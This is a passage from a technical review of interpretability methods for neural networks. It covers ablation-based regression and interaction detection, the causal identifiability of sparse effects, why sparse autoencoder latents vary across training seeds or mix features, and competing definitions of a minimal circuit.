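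In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) randomly masked sentences of a supplied text to find out which ones led a language model to its response.

1. Delete a random subset of the sentences, each subset being equally likely.
2. Measure the probability p that the model gives its original response, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)). Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so effects on them cannot keep adding up, but effects on this scale can.
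3. Repeat this for many masks, and fit a Lasso with one coefficient per sentence.

In one example, the text had 98 sentences about the weather in Antarctica, and 32 runs were enough for an accurate model. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of removing both was nearly the sum of their separate effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested the sparsity assumption by counting the sentences whose removal changed the probability of the response by a factor of at least two. There were usually few, even in long texts. On three benchmarks with up to 1,000 examples each, the method with 32 runs matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and the removal of one sentence at a time. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same procedure to individual tokens and also reports that the Lasso can work with fewer ablations than candidates.

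The candidates in these studies are pieces of the input, so the results show which parts of the input the model relied on, but not how it processed them. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) applied regression to internal components of image classifiers: convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) in two networks and rows of weight matrices in a third. In each run, they set a random 5% or 10% of the components to zero and recorded how far the correct class's score exceeded the highest score of any wrong class. They had more runs than components, so they were able to use ordinary regression without a sparsity penalty.

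| Network and dataset | Components | Runs | Runs per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 22 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 | 100,000 | 4.4 |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | 82,944 | 200,000 | 2.4 |

Shah and colleagues then predicted the outputs for new random masks. The average correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.74 for the first network and 0.65 for the second. Adding up the effects of removing one component at a time, the best alternative for the second network, gave only 0.34. They also used the coefficients to choose eight of the 22,720 components to switch off, which reduced accuracy on images of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy intact. Still, a correlation of 0.65 means the linear model accounts for only about 42% of the variation. Interactions between components are a likely cause of this shortfall,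 since there were more than four runs per component and therefore no lack of equations.

The phrase "never fails to impress" in a film review shows how a linear model can miss an interaction. In an idealised version, the sentence scores +1 with both "never" and "fails", −1 with only one of them, and +1 with neither. A researcher who removes one word at a time from the full sentence would see the score fall each time and conclude that both words have positive effects. Under random masks, each word raises the score when the other is present and lowers it when the other is absent. These effects cancel, so both linear coefficients are zero, however many runs there are.

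*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) finds such interactions without listing them all. It represents the output as a sum of terms, one for each possible set of inputs. Each input is recorded as +1 when on and −1 when off, and each term is a coefficient times the product of the entries for its set. The review then has a single nonzero term, the product of the entries for "never" and "fails".

The method chooses groups of masks that sort the terms into a few hundred bins, and the researcher can compute only the total of each bin. If few terms are large, many bins contain just one large term. To identify that term, the researcher reruns the group with certain inputs flipped. The total changes sign if the term's set contains an odd number of flipped inputs, so a series of flips reveals the set. Kang and colleagues choose the flips using an error-correcting code, a technique for repairing messages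 sent over noisy channels, so they can identify the set even if noise corrupts some of the signs.

SPEX handles up to about 1,000 inputs. On three datasets, its predictions for new masks were up to about 20% more accurate than those of methods that score inputs separately. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the interactions are not sparse. It also needs about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs and interactions of up to five, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). That is far fewer than the 79 million possible sets of up to five inputs, but 200 times the number of inputs.

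Butler and colleagues reduced the number of runs by a factor of about ten by assuming more structure. In two tasks they found that interactions are mostly hierarchical, meaning that if three inputs have an important joint effect, the pairs among them usually do too. They therefore fit a large collection of small decision trees to the results of random masks. A tree is built by splitting the data on one input and then splitting each part again, so it easily captures an interaction if one of the inputs also matters by itself. About 200 terms extracted from the trees predicted as well as the full collection. As the number of runs grew, the Lasso's accuracy levelled off, while that of the trees kept improving. In simulations, the trees did worse on sparse interactions without a hierarchy, such as the idealised film review.

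They also applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions on American history. They studied three groups of three neighbouring layers, with 96 heads in each group. The model stayed more accurate when they used the interactions they had found to choose which heads to remove than when they used the Lasso or the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions also made up a larger share of the effects in the deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Bair and colleagues treat interactions as noise in their search for mathematical heads, which may be less safe in deeper layers, although this evidence comes from one model and one subject.

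### A theorem on many experiments

In *Many Experiments, Few Repetitions, Unpaired Data, and Sparse Effects*, Schur, Pfister and colleagues (2026) prove when a sparse set of causes can be identified from a limited number of experiments. Their motivating example comes from biology, where researchers may want to know how the activity of many genes affects a cell's growth. Measuring gene activity often destroys the cell, so each cell yields either the gene measurements X or the outcome Y, but not both. Unmeasured factors may also influence both X and Y.

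The solution is to take averages within each experiment. If the experiment affects Y only through X, the unmeasured factors contribute the same amount to average growth in every experiment. After one subtracts the overall averages, this leaves

ȳ_k = x̄_k1 β_1 + x̄_k2 β_2 + … + x̄_kp β_p

for experiment k, where ȳ_k is the average outcome, x̄_kj is the average of variable j, and β_j is its causal effect. Each experiment is one sample, and a regression on these averages estimates causes instead of associations.

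The theorem concerns mechanisms with at most s causes. The true β is always the unique sparsest solution if and only if no non-zero vector in the null space has 2s or fewer non-zero entries. This is the spark condition applied to a table of experiments. It requires at least 2s experiments, because with fewer, any 2s columns are linearly dependent. For 10 causes the minimum is 20 experiments, whether there are 100 candidates or a million. If the experiments are described only by their labels, subtracting the overall averages makes one equation redundant, so the minimum becomes 21.

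These numbers are necessary but not sufficient, because twenty experiments that all disturb the same gene in the same way provide only one distinct equation. The theorem also assumes that effects are linear and the same in every experiment, that the averages are known exactly, and that someone can find the sparsest solution. In practice, Schur and colleagues search for it with an L1 penalty. Their proof that this method finds the right causes requires a stronger condition on small groups of columns and a minimum size for every true effect.

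When each experiment has few repetitions, the measured averages of X are noisy. With a single variable, this noise biases the estimated effect towards zero, and adding more experiments does not remove the bias. Schur and colleagues correct this by splitting the measurements of X into separate groups and combining averages from different groups, whose errors are independent.

Neural networks are easier to study in some respects, since a researcher can record X and Y in the same run and repeat the run exactly. Ensuring that experiments affect the outcome only through X is harder. If a researcher adds random vectors to a layer's activations and records the SAE latents as X, part of each change reaches the output without appearing in any latent, because the dictionary never represents the activations perfectly. The regression may then assign the latents effects that they don't have. Ablation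 masks avoid this problem because the mask is itself X.

### What an ablation measures

Switching off a component differs from removing it. Shah and colleagues note that setting weights or activations to zero shifts the network's activations systematically away from their usual range, and that their coefficients predict the effect of that shift. Later layers may receive inputs unlike those they received in training. If the output then collapses, the component may have been doing the task, or the later layers may have been unable to handle the unfamiliar input.

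The result of an intervention can depend on the replacement value. Suppose a component's output varies only between 4.9 and 5.1 across all prompts, and the behaviour score is twice that output. Replacing the output with zero lowers the score by about 10, while replacing it with its average, 5, changes the score by at most 0.2. The component looks essential in the first test and irrelevant in the second. Both results are correct, because the network depends on receiving a value near 5 but the component does little to distinguish one prompt from another. A researcher who wants to know why the model refuses some requests and answers others would learn more from the second test.

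Masks that remove half the components give the most information per run if effects are additive, but they take the network furthest from normal operation. Removing only 5% keeps it closer, but takes about five times as many runs to reach the same precision at the same noise level. The share of components removed also changes what the coefficients mean, since each one averages a component's effect over the states of all the others. Shah and colleagues' correlation of 0.74 was for masks that removed 10% of components, as in the runs used for fitting. It fell to 0.70 when the new masks removed 12.5%, and to 0.68 at 15%.

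More targeted interventions have problems too. In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation with its value from another prompt. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that patching results are sensitive to the experimental design. It also cites cases in which patching part of an activation vector changed the behaviour as predicted, but did so by activating an alternate pathway, so the explanation it seemed to confirm was an illusion.

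### Causes at different depths

Even perfect interventions don't always single out one set of features. Suppose feature C in a later layer is the sum of features A and B in an early layer, and the output y equals C. On a prompt where A and B are both 1, interventions have the following results.

| Intervention | A | B | C | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
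| Set B to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set C to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 0, hold C at 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

All three features cause the output, since changing any one of them changes y. The last row shows that A acts only through C. This also differs from causal redundancy, because turning C off removes the output even though A and B are intact.

Without interventions, C equals A + B on every prompt, so the weights (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) fit equally well however many prompts the researcher collects. A preference for sparsity then selects C alone. Setting C to zero breaks the tie, because the row becomes (1, 1, 0) with an output of 0, which only the weights (0, 0, 1) fit. Setting A or B to zero does not break it if the design matrix contains the resulting activations, because the network recomputes C and C = A + B still holds.

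The result changes if the design matrix contains masks instead of activations. Suppose each feature is on or off with equal probability, recorded as 1 or 0. Switching on C raises the output by 1 on average, while switching on A or B raises it by 0.5, because A and B affect the output only when C is on. With enough runs, a linear regression on the masks gives these averages as its coefficients. This regression estimates total effects, which include effects that pass through other features, whereas the regression on activations estimates direct effects, which only C has. A researcher who reports "the causes" of a behaviour therefore has to say which kind of effect the regression measured.

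The number of features doesn't determine which explanation is better here. C alone is the shorter list, but it omits how the network computes C. A and B explain that step but omit how later layers use the result. A researcher can reasonably prefer the smaller of two rival sets from the same layer, because both are meant to explain the same step. If the sets come from different layers, both may be part of the mechanism, and the researcher can test this by changing the earlier features while holding the later ones fixed.

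## When the candidate features are themselves learned

The methods so far take the columns of the design matrix as given. This is reasonable for neurons and attention heads, because the network's designers put them there. But the latents of an SAE come from a second round of training, and another run might produce different ones. A few selected latents can be a mechanism only if that training finds the network's real variables.

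### Two unknowns in one objective

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, write out the standard training objective. For an activation vector h, the encoder and decoder compute

z = ReLU(Wh + b) and ĥ = Dz + c

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is the direction of one latent and has length 1. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

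‖h − ĥ‖² + φ‖z‖₁

on average over many activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is an L1 penalty of strength φ. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise double every direction and halve every strength, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. A TopK SAE has no penalty. It keeps the k largest strengths for each vector and sets the others to zero.

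Even a researcher who knew the true dictionary D would still have to find the sparse strengths z for each vector. This is the regression problem from earlier, and its solution is guaranteed to be unique only if the directions do not overlap too much. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries with so little overlap. It also suggests that the usual encoder is too simple to find the sparse solution. A ReLU latent is active whenever h lies on one side of a fixed plane, but whether a direction belongs in the sparsest fit depends on which other directions could explain the same part of h, and one plane cannot generally capture that.

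Learning the dictionary as well adds a second ambiguity. Let the columns of H be many activation vectors and the columns of Z their strengths, so that H = DZ. For any invertible matrix M,

DZ = (DM)(M⁻¹Z)

so DM is another dictionary that fits equally well. Only the requirement that the strengths be sparse and non-negative rules out most choices of M. If every activation vector contains a single feature, the vectors lie along separate rays, and each ray reveals one direction of the dictionary. If two features always occur together at similar strengths, the vectors fill part of the wedge between their directions and never reach its edges. Many pairs of directions then describe the data equally well.

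Unlike with a fixed dictionary, more prompts can help here, because they show the same directions in new combinations.

### What the theory guarantees

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that data can determine the true features even when their number is unknown and exceeds the number of dimensions. Among other conditions, the proof requires a limit on the number of features in each activation vector and at least as many vectors as features. The theorem identifies the smallest set of features that explains the data, so it assumes that the smallest set is the right one.

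A dictionary can be identifiable in this sense without being what an SAE learns. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies when the true dictionary minimises the SAE's objective. The true dictionary does so in the limit where almost every activation vector contains only one feature, provided that the SAE has enough latents and no two true directions have a positive inner product. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy the inner-product condition, so the result does not cover a network that represents four or eight times as many features as it has dimensions.

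Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse SAEs and several related methods together. They assume that activations are sums of true feature directions w_i with non-negative strengths. When features are rare enough, the average reconstruction error is approximately

Σ M_i ‖w_i − Dσ(Ww_i)‖²

where the sum runs over the true features, M_i reflects how often and how strongly feature i occurs by itself, and σ is ReLU, TopK or a similar rule. Their bound on the approximation requires that no more than about one feature be active at a time. The true dictionary has an error close to zero if its directions are nearly at right angles. But zero error requires only that the SAE reconstruct each w_i, and when latents outnumber true features, false dictionaries can do that too.

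For example, suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE has these three latents (with directions not scaled to length 1, for readability):

| Strength for the activation vector (x, y) | Direction |
|---|---|
| x + y | (0.5, 0.5) |
| x − y, or 0 if negative | (0.5, −0.5) |
| y − x, or 0 if negative | (−0.5, 0.5) |

For the vector (1, 0), the first two latents have strength 1, the third has strength 0, and the sum is (1, 0). The SAE reconstructs every non-negative combination of the two features without error, yet none of its latents points along a true feature. A strict limit on the number of active latents would rule out this dictionary, because it needs two latents to represent one feature. If a TopK SAE allows more active latents than there are active features, reconstruction error cannot rule the dictionary out. Tang and colleagues show a similar result with four true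 features, where the error was close to zero but the learned directions did not match the true ones.

### Where training can stop

Training may also fail to reach the lowest error. Tang and colleagues give an example with the same two features and two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. Suppose the first latent responds to both features and has the direction (0.5, 0.5), while the second never activates. Either feature is then reconstructed as (0.5, 0.5), for a total squared error of 1, compared with 0 for the true dictionary. The average of the two features is already the best decoder direction for this encoder, and no small change to the encoder reduces the error while the decoder is fixed. The second latent receives no training signal because it is never active.

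They prove that such resting points are common. If an encoder can divide the true features among latents so that at least one latent gets several features, a resting point exists for that division. Each is a partial minimum, where changing the encoder or the decoder alone does not reduce the error, though changing both together might. The proof does not cover how often training ends at one. Resetting inactive latents during training lowered the final error of an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, which is consistent with training otherwise getting stuck.

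Tang and colleagues also built a benchmark with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions and trained SAEs with 16,000 latents on it. They counted a feature as recovered if the cosine similarity between its direction and the closest latent's was above 0.95. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) A TopK SAE recovered 85% of the features, but a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty recovered none. The ReLU SAE's average best similarity was 0.21, compared with about 0.15 for 16,000 random directions. Its poor result may be due more to the chosen penalty strength than to the type of SAE. About ten features were active at a time, which is outside the range where the theory's approximation is accurate, so the benchmark tests whether the theory's predictions hold beyond that range.

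One remedy, feature anchoring, adds a penalty that holds some latents to directions the researcher already knows. This raised the TopK SAE's recovery of the remaining features to 88%. For real networks, the proposed anchors are the average activations of labelled groups, so the extra information comes from the researcher's labels.

### Too much sparsity

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found that the wrong number of active latents changes what the latents represent. Most developers treat this number as a trade-off, with fewer latents making an explanation easier to read and more latents making it more accurate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso created artificial activations from 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, with about 11 active at a time. Some features tended to occur together, and others tended to occur apart. The two then trained SAEs that allowed an average of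 5, 11 or 18 active latents.

The SAE with 11 active latents learned the true features. With 18, many latents were correct, but others mixed features together. With 5, every latent mixed several features.

To see why in a smaller case, suppose features A and B each have strength 1 and are at right angles, and the inputs A, B and A + B are equally common. The SAE has two latents but may use only one per input. The table gives the squared error for the true dictionary and for one in which B's latent tilts towards A.

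| Input | Latents A and B | Latents A and 0.53A + 0.85B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.28 |
| A + B | 1 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.13 |

The tilted latent is worse when B occurs alone but much better when both features occur, since the true dictionary must then leave one of them out. Even a slight tilt helps, because tilting by a small angle θ adds about θ² to the error on B and removes about 2θ from the error on A + B. Training therefore moves away from the true dictionary even if it starts there. If two latents can be active, the true dictionary has no error, so tilting cannot improve it.

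Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this result for any limit below the true number of active features. In their 50-feature model with 5 active latents, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary. A researcher who compares SAEs by their error at a given sparsity, as is common, would therefore reject the correct dictionary. Features that rarely occur together also get mixed, but with a negative sign. They give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a small negative amount of "Harry Potter".

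If the limit on active latents starts too low, raising it later in training does not fully correct the latents. Many were still wrong after the limit rose from 2 to 11, whereas the SAE learned the true features when the limit fell from 20 to 11.

Nobody knows the right number of active latents for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average similarity between latents' directions, which should rise when latents mix the same features. In the 50-feature model, this average was lowest at 11 active latents. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply when the number of active latents fell below about 200. Across more than 100 tasks, classifiers that used only a few of an SAE's latents also performed best when the SAE had about 200 active. Many published SAEs have fewer than 100.

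The measure is better for ruling out numbers that are too low than for finding the right one, because it was nearly flat over a wide range for one Gemma layer. It is easiest to interpret when the true features are at right angles, as in the 50-feature model. If a network has more features than dimensions, some of the similarity between latents may be correct.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when one latent in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent that responds to both the financial and geographical senses of "bank". A larger dictionary may have separate latents for investment banks and river banks, which are easier to interpret, but it may also have latents that merely detect the word "bank" in any context. The number of latents in a mechanism therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary, not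 only on the network.

Feature absorption occurs when a specific latent takes over part of a general one. In an example Barez and colleagues describe, a latent for "starts with S" fails to activate on the word "short", because a latent for "short" activates instead and includes part of the "starts with S" direction.

The sparsity penalty favors absorption because absorption lowers the penalty without losing accuracy. Let P and Q be perpendicular directions of length 1, where P represents "starts with S" and Q represents whatever is particular to "short". On the word "short", the activation is P + Q. Two separate latents would have an L1 penalty of 2, while a single latent in the direction 0.707P + 0.707Q would have a strength, and therefore a penalty, of 1.414. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, and the general latent still handles the other words that start with S. By the same arithmetic,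 C alone had a lower L1 penalty than A and B in the earlier three-feature example.

Tang and colleagues prove that whenever an encoder can group specific concepts under general ones, it can also produce a pattern with absorption. This helps explain why absorption persists even when training is careful.

In a regression on absorbed latents, some entries in a correctly named column are wrong. A researcher who ablates the "starts with S" latent might find no effect on "short" and wrongly conclude that the network does not use the first letter there. Barez and colleagues describe a test for absorption that uses a linear classifier trained to detect the latent's concept. The test looks for inputs on which the classifier responds strongly, the latent is inactive, and another active latent's direction resembles the classifier's.

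### Different seeds, different latents

If the data and the objective determined the dictionary, the random seed would not matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differed only in their seed. Their main pair of TopK SAEs had 32,768 latents each and reconstructed the output of one layer of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

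The order of latents is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same counterpart and both similarities were at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of the latents were shared, compared with 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. The threshold is far above chance, but it is not strict, since it allows directions up to about 45 degrees apart.

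Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of an average SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more latents active at once reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local minima of the SAE objective.

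Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. The researchers had a language model describe each latent, then scored how well the description separated texts that activated it from texts that did not. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87, compared with an average of 0.72. Its counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else. A clear description is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same latent.

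### Subspaces that recur when latents do not

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) measured how reliably latents reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and changing only the starting weights. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at a time. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a matching latent, meaning one whose decoder direction had a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it had a match in at most 5%.

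On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is not directly comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42%, which also required the encoder directions to match and came from a different model and a larger dictionary. The table shows how the type of SAE affected the results for GPT-2.

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
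| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets any strength below it to zero. The ReLU SAEs were the most stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Among the TopK SAEs, stability fell as the number of active latents rose. A researcher who considered only stability would therefore choose a low number, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that latents mix features when the number is low. More training reduced the unstable share, but in the main setting it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

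Unstable latents also mattered less to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. They activated on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to compensate. Removing the stable latents still did more damage. Descriptions of unstable latents more often concerned spelling or punctuation, and 39% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

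However, the unstable latents together occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main dimensions from one seed also described the unstable latents of other seeds well. The SAEs had learned much the same region of activation space but represented it with different directions.

To test whether this could happen with real underlying features, the researchers built artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3 and different features can produce the same sum. If all features are equally likely, about half of the activations contain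 at least two of the 20. The researchers partly recovered the 20 features by looking only at examples in which a single unstable latent was active.

This shows that crowding in a small subspace is enough to cause instability. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove that every unstable latent in a language model has this cause. Where crowding is the cause, a researcher can reasonably claim that a behaviour depends on a particular subspace, but not that it depends on one latent within it.

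Several SAEs can be combined into a more stable dictionary. The same team pooled the latents from SAEs trained with different seeds, removed near-duplicates, and used the most reproducible ones to initialize a new SAE. After brief training, it reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

### A penalty on the weights

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added an L2 penalty on the SAE's weights to make training more reproducible. In the language model experiments, the decoder directions had a fixed length, so the penalty acted only on the encoder. They trained TopK SAEs on one layer of Pythia-70M with three seeds and judged which latents were shared across seeds by a criterion similar to Paulo and Belrose's. Among latents that had not collapsed, the penalty raised the shared fraction from under 2% to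 about 35%.

Much of this increase came from having fewer latents. In the SAEs with 40 active latents, 16,384 latents survived without the penalty and 1,699 with it. At those sizes, the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a smaller relative increase than in the percentage shared. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they did not test one.

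They also tested steering, in which a researcher adds a latent's direction to the network's activations and checks whether the text changes as the latent's description predicts. They sampled 300 latents from each SAE and tested those with usable descriptions on three prompts each, with a language model judging the results. The success rate was 6.3% (57 of 900 attempts) without the penalty and 13.0% (72 of 555) with it. The second figure excludes 115 of the 300 latents from the penalised SAE, which had no usable description. Counting three failures for each of these would reduce the success rate to 8.0%. The penalty may therefore have helped mainly by making it easier to recognise which latents were worth steering.

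### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A stronger test of whether SAEs find a network's real variables is to train one on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes, with weights randomised in several ways. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well as SAEs trained on the original models, both on reconstruction and on automatically generated descriptions.

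Differences between the input words may be enough to explain this, as with the earlier classifiers on random networks. A latent that responds to a particular word can have an accurate description without being part of any learned computation. Heap and colleagues conclude that these scores alone do not show that an SAE has found features the network computes with. They recommend routine comparisons with random networks and measures of how abstract a latent is.

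Gerasimov and colleagues later found that the stability of SAE latents across seeds distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When they trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, leaving mostly unstable ones, over a wide range of similarity thresholds. Descriptions of the random network's latents could still score highly. Stability therefore reflects something that training added, though this evidence comes from one small model.

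### Useful descriptions and causal use

Paulo and Belrose propose treating SAE latents as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a complete list of the features a network truly uses. On this view, an unstable latent can still be useful. For example, a company that uses latents to detect harmful requests can measure how well they work on new requests, and it doesn't matter if another seed would have produced different latents that work equally well.

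This is a good defence of SAEs as tools for description and monitoring, but a claim about mechanism must meet a higher standard. If a researcher says that a model refuses a request because of latent 4,012, and a second SAE explains the same refusal without any similar latent, the data give no reason to prefer either account. A broader claim, such as how concentrated the causal effects are, may be more stable. *PhysSAE* (2026) trained several SAEs on each of a set of networks that solve physics equations. Matched latents from different SAE seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35, but the paper's measure of causal concentration was stable across networks trained with different seeds. This result is only suggestive, because the first comparison varies the SAE seed and the second varies the network seed.

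Stability across runs does not show that a network uses a latent, either. In the example with A and B, suppose A occurs alone more often than B does. Then the best-fitting dictionary tilts B's latent towards A, so every run that finds the best fit learns the same wrong direction for B.

Braun and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 small show a similar gap in a real network. Ordinary SAEs trained with different seeds learned similar latents, but they needed about 69 active latents per token to preserve the network's performance. SAEs trained directly to preserve the network's output needed about 28 for the same performance. Some of the reproducible latents must therefore have described patterns in the activations that mattered little to the output.

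The SAEs trained only on output preserved the network's behaviour with fewer latents, but those latents differed greatly between seeds, and the later layers' activations no longer resembled the original ones. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility". Braun and colleagues restored the similarity between seeds by also training their SAEs to reproduce the later layers' activations, which took about 37 active latents.

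To test whether the network uses a latent, Barez and colleagues suggest checking whether ablating it removes the associated concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the expected behaviour, and whether it affects only that concept. A negative ablation result is the hardest to interpret, because another latent may have absorbed part of the concept.

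## What it means for a circuit to be minimal

A regression gives each candidate feature a coefficient, but a component is either in a circuit or out of it, so researchers who look for circuits choose a support directly. They want a circuit that behaves like the full network when they ablate everything else, which takes the place of an exact fit, and they try to remove as many components as possible instead of adding a penalty. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) note in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers generally consider smaller circuits easier to interpret. But "minimal" has several meanings, and a circuit can be minimal in some of these senses while being much larger than necessary.

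### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) lists faithfulness, completeness and minimality as criteria that appear in circuit research.

To measure how faithfully a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour, a researcher ablates every component outside the circuit and usually calculates a score:

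faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (network − baseline)

Each term is a measure of performance, such as the probability of the right answer minus the average probability of the wrong ones. The baseline is the full network's performance on a corrupted prompt, which lacks the information needed to answer. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full network, and 0 means it does no better than the baseline.

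Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, found that this score is unstable on single prompts. On one multiple-choice question about marketing, the language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had a performance of −0.04, the baseline was −0.16, and a circuit reached 0.10. The circuit's score was 2.15, although it behaved quite differently from the network. Wu and Barez propose a measure that penalises deviations in both directions:

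1 − min(|network − circuit| / |network − baseline|, 1)

This gives the same circuit a score of 0. Both measures vary by degree, so a researcher has to decide how high a score counts as faithful, and a lower threshold allows smaller circuits.

The size of the smallest explanation also depends on which inputs it must cover. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies which input variables can be removed from a fixed system, using a digit classifier whose images consist of 16 blocks. Keeping 11 blocks was enough to preserve every prediction on 510 held-out images, but preserving the predictions for all possible combinations of block values took 15. Similarly, a circuit that is minimal on a set of test prompts may be too small for other prompts.

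A circuit is complete if it includes everything the network uses for the behaviour. One test is to remove the same components from both the circuit and the network, then check whether the two still behave the same way. If the network keeps working and the circuit fails, the circuit leaves out another way the network produces the behaviour.

A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary components. This criterion can conflict with completeness, because a backup mechanism is unnecessary as long as the main one works.

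### Four notions of minimality

Hadad and colleagues assume that a researcher has some yes-or-no test of faithfulness. They then define four notions of minimality, from weakest to strongest:

- A faithful circuit is quasi-minimal if it contains at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful. This notion comes from Adolfi and colleagues.
- It is locally minimal if removing any single component makes it unfaithful.
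- It is subset-minimal if removing any group of components, of whatever size, makes it unfaithful.
- It is cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit in the network has fewer components.

Their example is a network with two inputs, x_1 and x_2, which can each be 0 or 1. It has six components:

- v_1 copies the second input, x_2.
- v_2 and v_3 both copy the first input, x_1.
- v_4 and v_5 both compute x_1 ⊕ x_2.
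- v_6 is always 0.

The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The network combines all six components with ⊕. Any value combined with itself gives 0, so v_2 cancels v_3, v_4 cancels v_5, and the output is x_2. A circuit is faithful here if its components combine to x_2 for every input.

Consider the circuit {v_1, v_2, v_3}. Removing v_1 leaves x_1 ⊕ x_1, which is always 0. Removing v_2 or v_3 leaves x_1 ⊕ x_2. All three removals give wrong outputs, so a researcher who removes one component at a time would conclude that each is essential. But v_2 and v_3 are needed only to cancel each other, so removing both leaves v_1, which gives the right output for every input.

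The six components form 64 possible circuits, 16 of which are faithful. The table shows how many of those satisfy each notion.

| Notion | Number of circuits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | 16 | All six components |
| Locally minimal | 8 | {v_1, v_2, v_3} |
| Subset-minimal | 5 | {v_2, v_4} |
| Cardinally minimal | 1 | {v_1} |

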